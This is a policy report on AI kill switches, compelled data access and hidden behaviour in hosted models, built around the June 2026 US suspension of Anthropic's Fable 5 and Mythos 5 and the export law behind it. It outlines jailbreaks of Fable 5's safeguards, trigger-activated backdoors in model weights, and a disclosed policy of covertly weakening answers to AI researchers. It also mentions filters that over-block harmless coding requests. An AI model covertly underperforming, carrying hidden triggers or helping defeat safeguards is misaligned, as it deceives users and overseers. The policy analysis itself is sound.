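# Kill switches and back doors in AI services: why governments distrust closed-weight models from other countries

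## What are kill switches and back doors in an AI service?

A kill switch is the power of an AI provider, or of its government, to stop or degrade a service that a customer relies on. A back door is a way, hidden from the customer, to get data out of a system or control what it does. Governments worry about both because most of them rent their best AI from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems.

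The worry grew in June 2026, when a US order about foreign users led Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) recounts that in the same month Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of proposals meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. This aim is usually called digital sovereignty, which means a state's ability to decide for itself how the technology it relies on operates and who can interfere with it.

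### Closed and open weights

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on suitable chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks but is far too big to run on an office computer.

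The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's weights. Customers use the model as a service, sending text to someone else's machines and getting text back, or in rarer cases the vendor sets up a locked installation at the customer's site. Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way. OpenAI runs a programme for foreign governments that adapts its models to local languages and helps build local data centres. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even under this programme the buyer gets access without ownership and cannot inspect or modify the underlying system.

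The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model's weights. The Chinese models Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are prominent examples. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without its developer's help or permission.

An AI service is more than its weights, though. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and sells Fable 5 to the public with extra filters. The customer of a hosted model therefore depends on both the weights and everything the company puts around them, and most of the opportunities to interfere are in those surrounding parts.

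### The path of one request

Suppose an official in a European health ministry asks Fable 5 to summarise a confidential draft pandemic plan. The ministry has a business account, and its own software sends the request through the provider's programming interface (API).

The provider's servers first check the account, and can turn away a person, an organisation, a whole country or everybody. Anthropic already refuses companies that are more than 50 per cent owned from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It can also ask individual users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but Techzine reported that these new checks do not cover business and API customers. In June 2026 Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so everyone lost the two models. Better identity checks would spare domestic users next time, but would also make it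 easier to cut off foreigners.

The request travels from the ministry to the provider over the internet in encrypted form. A network operator on the route can block it and can see which two parties are communicating and when, but normally cannot read the draft. This protection ends when the request reaches the provider. Chavez explains that encryption works best while data is stored or in transit, and that encryption alone does not protect data once a service has to process it. If the ministry bought its access through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), a second firm also handles the connection.

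Anthropic next runs automated safety checks, known as classifiers, on every request to Fable. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks cover everything that goes into the model, including attached files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. A pandemic plan with a chapter on virology might well do so. When a check is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers and a notice informs the user. On the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has arranged for a substitute model. By this point, Anthropic's software has scanned the whole draft and can stop the request or change which model handles it.

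The provider then runs the text through the model's weights on its chips, and can alter the answer at this stage without leaving a visible sign. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people working on the most advanced AI models. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved it. In that passage, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The methods it listed were rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and applying a small extra round of training to part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

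Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company made the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The episode is good evidence that a provider can weaken its answers on a chosen topic without the customer being able to tell from the reply alone. The three methods would work on any subject that a classifier can recognise, not only AI research. The episode offers little evidence of bad intent towards foreign customers, since Anthropic itself published the policy and applied it by subject, whatever the user's country.

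The provider may keep a record after the model has run. Some customers negotiate an agreement called zero data retention. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that under such an agreement, no prompts, outputs or usage data are kept after the request is processed. That option is not available for Fable 5. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days, and explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it needs the data to study and block attempts to get round its safeguards. The rule applies even when the customer goes through another company's cloud, and Anthropic keeps flagged material for much longer, according to TokenKarma. The length of storage matters a good deal to the ministry because a company that has deleted a draft can no longer hand it over or have it stolen.

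Finally, the reply travels back, and the provider can still cut it off partway. The official sees a summary and perhaps the name of a model, but cannot check whether the weights, filters and background instructions are the same as last week's. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

### Three powers

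This path creates three separate powers. The first is the kill switch in the strict sense, the power to cut the customer off. A cut-off is a use of that power. The second is compelled access, a government's legal power to make a provider hand over customers' data or assist surveillance. The third is the power to build in hidden behaviour, which is something a model or service does under certain conditions without the customer having been told. A trigger is the word, date or other input that sets off such behaviour.

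Political speeches often treat the first two as one. Chavez separates them as the "kill switch" and the "long arm", and Woodward and Rogoyski trace the same division to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their position at the hub of a global network. A state at the hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were financial messaging and the internet's infrastructure. Their scheme doesn't include hidden behaviour because a payments network carries its users' messages, whereas an AI model composes the answer, so whoever controls the model can also influence what the customer believes or does.

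The powers differ in how easily a customer can notice them. A ministry knows within minutes that its service has stopped. It may never learn that a provider has handed over its data, because US courts can order the provider to keep this secret, and a well-made hidden behaviour might go undetected in every test the ministry runs. Far more of the public evidence is therefore about cut-offs. The powers also need different remedies. A second supplier on standby is a sensible answer to a cut-off but does nothing about data that has already left the country.

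"Back door" is also a poor description of compelled access. A provider that obeys a court order usually retrieves the data knowingly and lawfully through its normal systems, although the customer does not know about it.

### Why there is no button

The provider of a hosted AI service can cut off a customer without the secret device that the term "kill switch" suggests. According to Chavez, American cloud companies control accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure in the ordinary course of business. A company can close a ministry's account in the same way it closes the account of a customer who has not paid.

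This commercial control becomes a tool of the state when a law lets a government command the provider. In the United States, the two most important kinds of law are sanctions, which forbid American companies to deal with a named person, body or state, and export controls, which forbid supplying a technology to certain foreign people, places or uses without a licence. Where either applies, the provider must obey the law, regardless of what it has promised the customer by contract. A provider can also act on its own. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service and needed no US order to do so.

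The US government disputes these terms. In a cable of 16 July 2026, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post carried, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave American diplomats the line "There is no government 'magic button.'" Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, had by contrast concluded from the events of June that the United States has a real kill switch and is willing to use it. The French MP Philippe Latombe agreed with him, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, although the title of its article rejects the term "kill switch". Rubio is right about the mechanism, but in June a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to cut off service, and the method matters little to customers who lose access.

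"Kill switch" has a second meaning in AI policy. Lawmakers who call for an "AI kill switch" usually want a way to shut down a dangerous model, for instance one that has escaped its operators' control. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected such calls in September 2026. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that such proposals leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A safety shutdown is aimed at the model, regardless of its users' nationality, whereas the kill switch that concerns foreign customers could cut them off from a working model because of a decision made in another country.

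A single shutdown can still be both. US officials issued the June order as a safety measure, because they feared that a way round Fable 5's safeguards had created a serious cybersecurity risk. But for a ministry in Europe or Asia, the order was a cut-off. Any legal power to halt a dangerous model is also a kill switch in the other sense if the model has customers abroad.

### Four ways to use a model

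The extent of each power depends on where the model runs and who operates it. An air-gapped installation (third row below) has no connection to outside networks, including the vendor's. The entries describe what is possible, regardless of how likely it is.

| Way of using the model | Cut-off | Compelled access | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted abroad by a foreign company | Immediate, by account, country or model | Covers whatever the company holds or can reach | Possible in the weights; the company can also add it to the service at any time |
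| Hosted at home by a foreign company | Still possible; a local operator may slow it down | Possible wherever the company can reach the data | As for hosting abroad |
| Closed weights in an air-gapped installation | No remote command works, but updates and support can stop | The vendor has nothing to hand over, if the isolation is complete | Possible in the weights; the vendor can change it only through an update |
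| Downloaded open weights on the customer's own machines | The copy keeps running; the developer can withhold later versions | None through the developer | Possible in the weights; the customer can examine and retrain them |

Hosting an AI service on domestic servers protects buyers less than they tend to assume. In June 2026 AWS, which has data centres in many countries, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", wherever the machines were located, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported. A sovereign cloud is a service set up so that a foreign government or parent company has less control over it. It can offer more protection when a local firm operates it. For example, the French company S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs Google's technology, though it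 still depends on Google for the software.

Air-gapped installations go further. Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell these disconnected systems, mostly for defence and intelligence work. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of them are, and warn that many European defence agencies may remain exposed because their systems are so closely tied to American suppliers.

A customer who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer, which removes the easiest ways to cut off the service or demand data. The benefit disappears if the customer runs the model on a rented foreign cloud or uses it through the developer's own website. Downloading does least to protect against behaviour hidden in the model itself. Researchers can retrain an open model to correct the faults they find, but *Project Greenhouse* cautions that correcting the behaviours they tested does not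 prove that every back door is gone.

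## What happened when the US cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On the evening of Friday 12 June it switched both off for every customer, because the US Commerce Department had forbidden it to supply them to foreigners without a licence. The department withdrew its order on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Two letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his notice of withdrawal and Anthropic's statements establish this sequence. The government's reasons are less clear, because Lutnick sent no technical evidence with the order and most accounts of the talks come from unnamed people on one side or the other.

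### From the release to the order

Anthropic had treated the Mythos models as dangerous from the start. In April it gave an early version only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted companies and agencies use Mythos to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. On 2 June it added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme. They reportedly included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (SBS Star, *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*).

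Some US officials were already uneasy about who was on that list. Financial News (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says that Anthropic took several days to name about 50 newly added organisations, and that the delay led the administration to consider export controls. Officials then found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware identifies it as SK Telecom, which sold its stake in the carrier China Unicom in 2009 but kept a residual interest worth about $17 million. The connection is thin and the story depends on unnamed officials, but if true, it would help explain why the government later treated a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as a problem of foreign access.

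Fable 5 went on sale a week after the expansion. Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private firms. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards that opens up a whole class of forbidden tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one. But on launch day, Xander Davies of AISI wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one within days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

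Amazon's researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and sells access to Anthropic's models. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) collects the press accounts of what followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, but Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

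The government has played down Jassy's part. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had complained when he testified to Congress in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Both accounts can be true if officials made their own assessment after Amazon alerted them.

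The two sides also disagree about the final hours. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before officials gave it 90 minutes to pull Fable 5. Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the weakness was narrow. Given those calls, the order probably came with some warning, though it may have been very short.

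### An order about foreigners

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm in Washington (11:21pm in Brussels). Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and their account appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

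The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad. US export rules can treat releasing a technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, known as a "deemed export". The ban therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to a French engineer working for an American bank in New York. Reports that describe the order as a ban on foreign countries leave out this part, which was the main reason Americans lost access too.

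The licence rule did not stop Americans in the United States from using Fable 5. But Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out most people abroad but missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as an engineer in New York. Business customers were harder to screen because a company's software sends requests from a single account, and the provider usually cannot tell which employee is behind each one.

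The legal technology company Legion has its headquarters in San Jose, California, but The Next Web (2026) reports that its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. A check of the company's address would have shown only an American customer. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for a mistake and had no time to build a nationality check, so its safest course was to turn both models off for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have cut off only the foreigners it could identify.

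It is less clear that the government set a 90-minute deadline. The figure also appears in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) by Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, which cites a lawsuit by Legion. Anthropic's public statements give the time the letter arrived and mention immediate effect, but not a number of minutes. According to those statements, the company announced the shutdown on 12 June, although Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it a day later.

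Anthropic's other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, which already answered requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. A ministry that had moved its work to Fable 5 could move it back to Opus 4.8 and continue with lower-quality results. Some members of Project Glasswing also kept an older preview version of Mythos. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed this to Bloomberg, while other members lost their access. Anthropic declined to explain to Bloomberg who still had access to what.

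### Two accounts of the danger

Reports differ, mostly in emphasis, on whether the letter gave a reason. Reuters wrote that Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. In the letter, Lutnick named the danger that the relevant export rules address, but offered no facts to show that it was real in this case. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

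Officials made more of their case through the press. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and that Anthropic denied the White House had ever raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. An administration official also told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

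Anthropic responded by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including Kimi K2.7 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere, including from China. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic's position in an open letter on 14 June.

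Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome. The tests also measured only what Amazon's technique had already got out of Fable 5, while officials had reason to fear what someone might get out of it next. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability, and a trick that gets past them proves they have a gap, even if the answer it produces is harmless.

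Anthropic replied that the gap did not give access to dangerous material. It had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got past them would usually reach only those. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got no further. It added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Kessler named it as the place where the department assesses such risks. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as grounds for an emergency order.

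The government's general concern was reasonable, given the strength of Mythos 5 and AISI's quick progress, but the public evidence that Amazon's finding justified an immediate worldwide ban is weak. In a letter of 18 June, two House members from each party asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the factual basis for the military intelligence risk, and an explanation of whether models still on sale had the same ability (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler testified a month later that an assessment existed but did not describe its findings. He also confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review, which he said the rules did not require.

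### How the models came back

Technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington on the weekend after the order and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed hands-off, which reduced friction. US officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it addressed the security concerns.

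In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick released only Mythos 5, and only to some users. The letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the chosen customers as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but Protect Democracy noted in August that their names were still secret.

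The letter changed nothing for Fable 5, so for several days it stayed off while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use. This sequence made sense if the government was now relying on knowing who the users were. A foreigner at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a foreign ministry could not regain access to either model without a licence.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "a license is no longer required" for either model. Some later reports call this a partial reversal, but that description fits only the letter of 26 June. The usual figure of 18 days counts from the order to its withdrawal. Ordinary users waited until 1 July for access, and those who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had only a promise that their access would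 return "as quickly as possible".

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, in countries that Anthropic serves | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on the government's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public again | The approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

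Anthropic restored access to the models after working closely with the government to train a new filter. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but this figure covers one known technique and is little guide to how the filter would handle a new one.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, but did not say how often. At launch, the company had told Fortune (2026) that at least 95 per cent of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers, but it gave no comparable figure when Fable returned. Customers everywhere thus got back a slightly less useful product because of a change that Anthropic had negotiated only with the US government. Anthropic did announce this change, unlike the undisclosed limits in Fable 5 at launch.

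The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated US agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
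- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. Such a scale might have slowed the rush to a ban in June, although officials could still ignore it.

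None of the four commitments concerns nationality. The order had barred foreigners, but the settlement improved a filter that applies to Americans and foreigners alike, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials most likely wanted the weakness fixed and used export controls because they were the legal tool available. Lawyers dispute whether export controls cover remote access to a model.

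The commitments are voluntary on paper. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though there was no public order. On 1 August, the White House said it had finished a framework for these reviews but did not publish the text or name the companies taking part.

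### Effects on customers abroad

There is little documented evidence of harm to foreign public bodies or companies. One reason is that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most organisations had not had time to build it into important work. Users could also fall back on Opus 4.8. The episode is therefore a good test of whether a US order can remove a model from foreign users within hours, but not of how much damage losing a long-established service would do.

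The most specific complaint came from Legion, an American company that builds tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued the US government on 23 June over the order, which barred its Canadian developers from using the two newest models, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Nolan, who reported his remark, did not name a hospital or give an example of disrupted care. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

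The export controls hit South Korea's new Glasswing members about ten days after they joined. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* quotes a ministry official who was still confirming the facts and an SK Telecom official who was monitoring the situation. Neither described any work that had stopped. The Korean members mainly lost the chance to look for flaws in their own systems with the best available tool. That loss could matter a good deal if an attacker found a flaw first, but any resulting harm would be very hard to trace to the order.

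In a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five US senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. They did not name the lab or show that the suspension caused the rise. They also made a broader and more persuasive argument that customers who cannot predict when they might lose an American model have a reason to plan for doing without it.

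The order's best-documented effect on a foreign public body was on ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, though accounts conflict. The Next Web lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations the order cut off, but also says Anthropic had only been in talks with ENISA a few days earlier. Chatham House says the EU received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days. ENISA probably lost access that Anthropic had promised but the agency had not yet used.

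Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations after the controls ended on 30 June, even though a licence was no longer necessary. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for international partners. ENISA began testing the model only around September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order does not explain the whole delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating the terms. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use.

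## Which laws let the US government stop an AI service abroad?

US export controls, which the Commerce Department runs, and sanctions, which the Treasury runs, can each force an AI company to stop serving foreigners. Congress didn't write either set of laws with hosted AI in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether someone abroad who uses a model on an American server has received an export. Officials can also pressure a company informally.

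| Route | Who acts | Who must obey | How quickly | What a provider can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | The Commerce Department | The company that receives it | On receipt | Whether using a model counts as an export |
| Entity List | The Commerce Department, with other departments | Anyone supplying a listed body with items under US export rules | Usually on publication | The same point; the listed body can also ask for its removal |
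| Sanctions | The president, then the Treasury | All American companies and citizens | Often the same day | Whether an exemption for information applies; courts usually defer to the president |
| Informal pressure | Any official with influence over the company | Nobody, legally | When the company gives in | Nothing, unless officials carry out a threat |

### A letter to one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, and normally controls a technology by describing it on a public list that every exporter has to check. BIS can skip that process with an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The law professor Rozenshtein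 (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The June letter to Anthropic was of this kind. Lutnick signed it and cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor fit for the June order, which covered foreigners from every country, whatever they used the model for. Mayer Brown calls this use of the regulation unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign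 intelligence services.

The deemed export rule extended the June order to foreigners inside the United States, but it does not count permanent residents as foreigners. The ban therefore applied to a French engineer in New York on a temporary work visa, but not to one with a green card.

A company may also use a controlled model without realising it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned customers to check sales platforms and programming tools that pass requests to Anthropic's models in the background. A foreign ministry that buys such a tool from a local supplier could lose some of the tool's functions because of a letter to Anthropic, even though the ministry has no contract with Anthropic.

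A provider that receives a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a government agency in court, so a provider that sues has to argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution. It must obey the letter in the meantime or risk criminal penalties. Anthropic chose to obey and negotiate.

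### Is using a model an export?

When an official in Warsaw sends a question to a model on an American server, her text travels to the United States and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the server. Whether the provider has exported anything depends on what the US government claims to control: the weights, the running model or its answers.

Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights, because sending them abroad or giving a foreigner a copy probably counts as exporting technology. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers who might be needed to fix a security problem.

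The June order also covered access to the running model, which BIS had long treated as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applies only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 meets these conditions, unless the answers themselves are controlled technology.

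The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code.

The essay anticipates a government reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. The essay compares this risk to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object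 code to source code, but BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the risk of distillation likewise should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

The government's better argument is that some of a model's answers count as controlled technology. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition could arguably cover some of a model's output. Working attack code that a model writes for a foreign user would be a plausible example, and the user clearly receives it. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models, including their harmless answers, and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the government would have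 to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is exactly the sort of dual-use ability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to give BIS power over hosted models, but it does not show that BIS already has it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

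Under the rules as they stood in June, the stronger argument is that ordinary access to a model is not an export. That argument is weaker for models that run outside the United States. If an American cloud company serves a closed model from a data centre in Germany, a copy of the weights has probably left the United States, and the government could more easily call that transfer an export. A European ministry that insists on local hosting may therefore weaken its provider's legal defence against a cut-off.

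### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

Legion made these arguments in its lawsuit of 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In the complaint, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the main sanctions law. Legion also argued that no existing export control category covered access to AI models in the cloud.

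No ruling in the case is publicly known. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which undid most of what the company was challenging. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June had also asked for the order's legal basis, according to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, but no public reply has settled the question.

The weakness of the government's legal case gives a foreign customer little protection. Courts usually take weeks or months to decide a new question of this kind, while a provider facing criminal penalties obeys within hours. If officials withdraw an order before a judge rules on it, they can use the same legal theory again.

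### The Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Entity List to name foreign companies and bodies that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to supply them with items covered by US export rules needs a licence. BIS can change these rules without advance notice or public comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). That notice concerns a 2025 rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed bodies, such as their subsidiaries. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect again, a foreign company could lose American supplies because of who owns it.

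In *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How* (2025), Trevor Rudolph, a former White House cybersecurity official, described how a president could use the list against European customers. He expected the licence requirement to bring services close to a halt. For hosted AI, the effect again depends on whether access is an export. A listing would more certainly stop chip shipments, and could stop new software for a locked installation at the customer's site. A cautious provider might close a listed customer's account anyway rather than risk breaking the law.

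### Sanctions

Sanctions largely avoid the argument about exports because they forbid dealings with a person or body, including selling them a service. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, then signs an order setting out the restrictions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies them and can name further targets. American companies must stop the forbidden dealings unless OFAC gives them a licence. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services.

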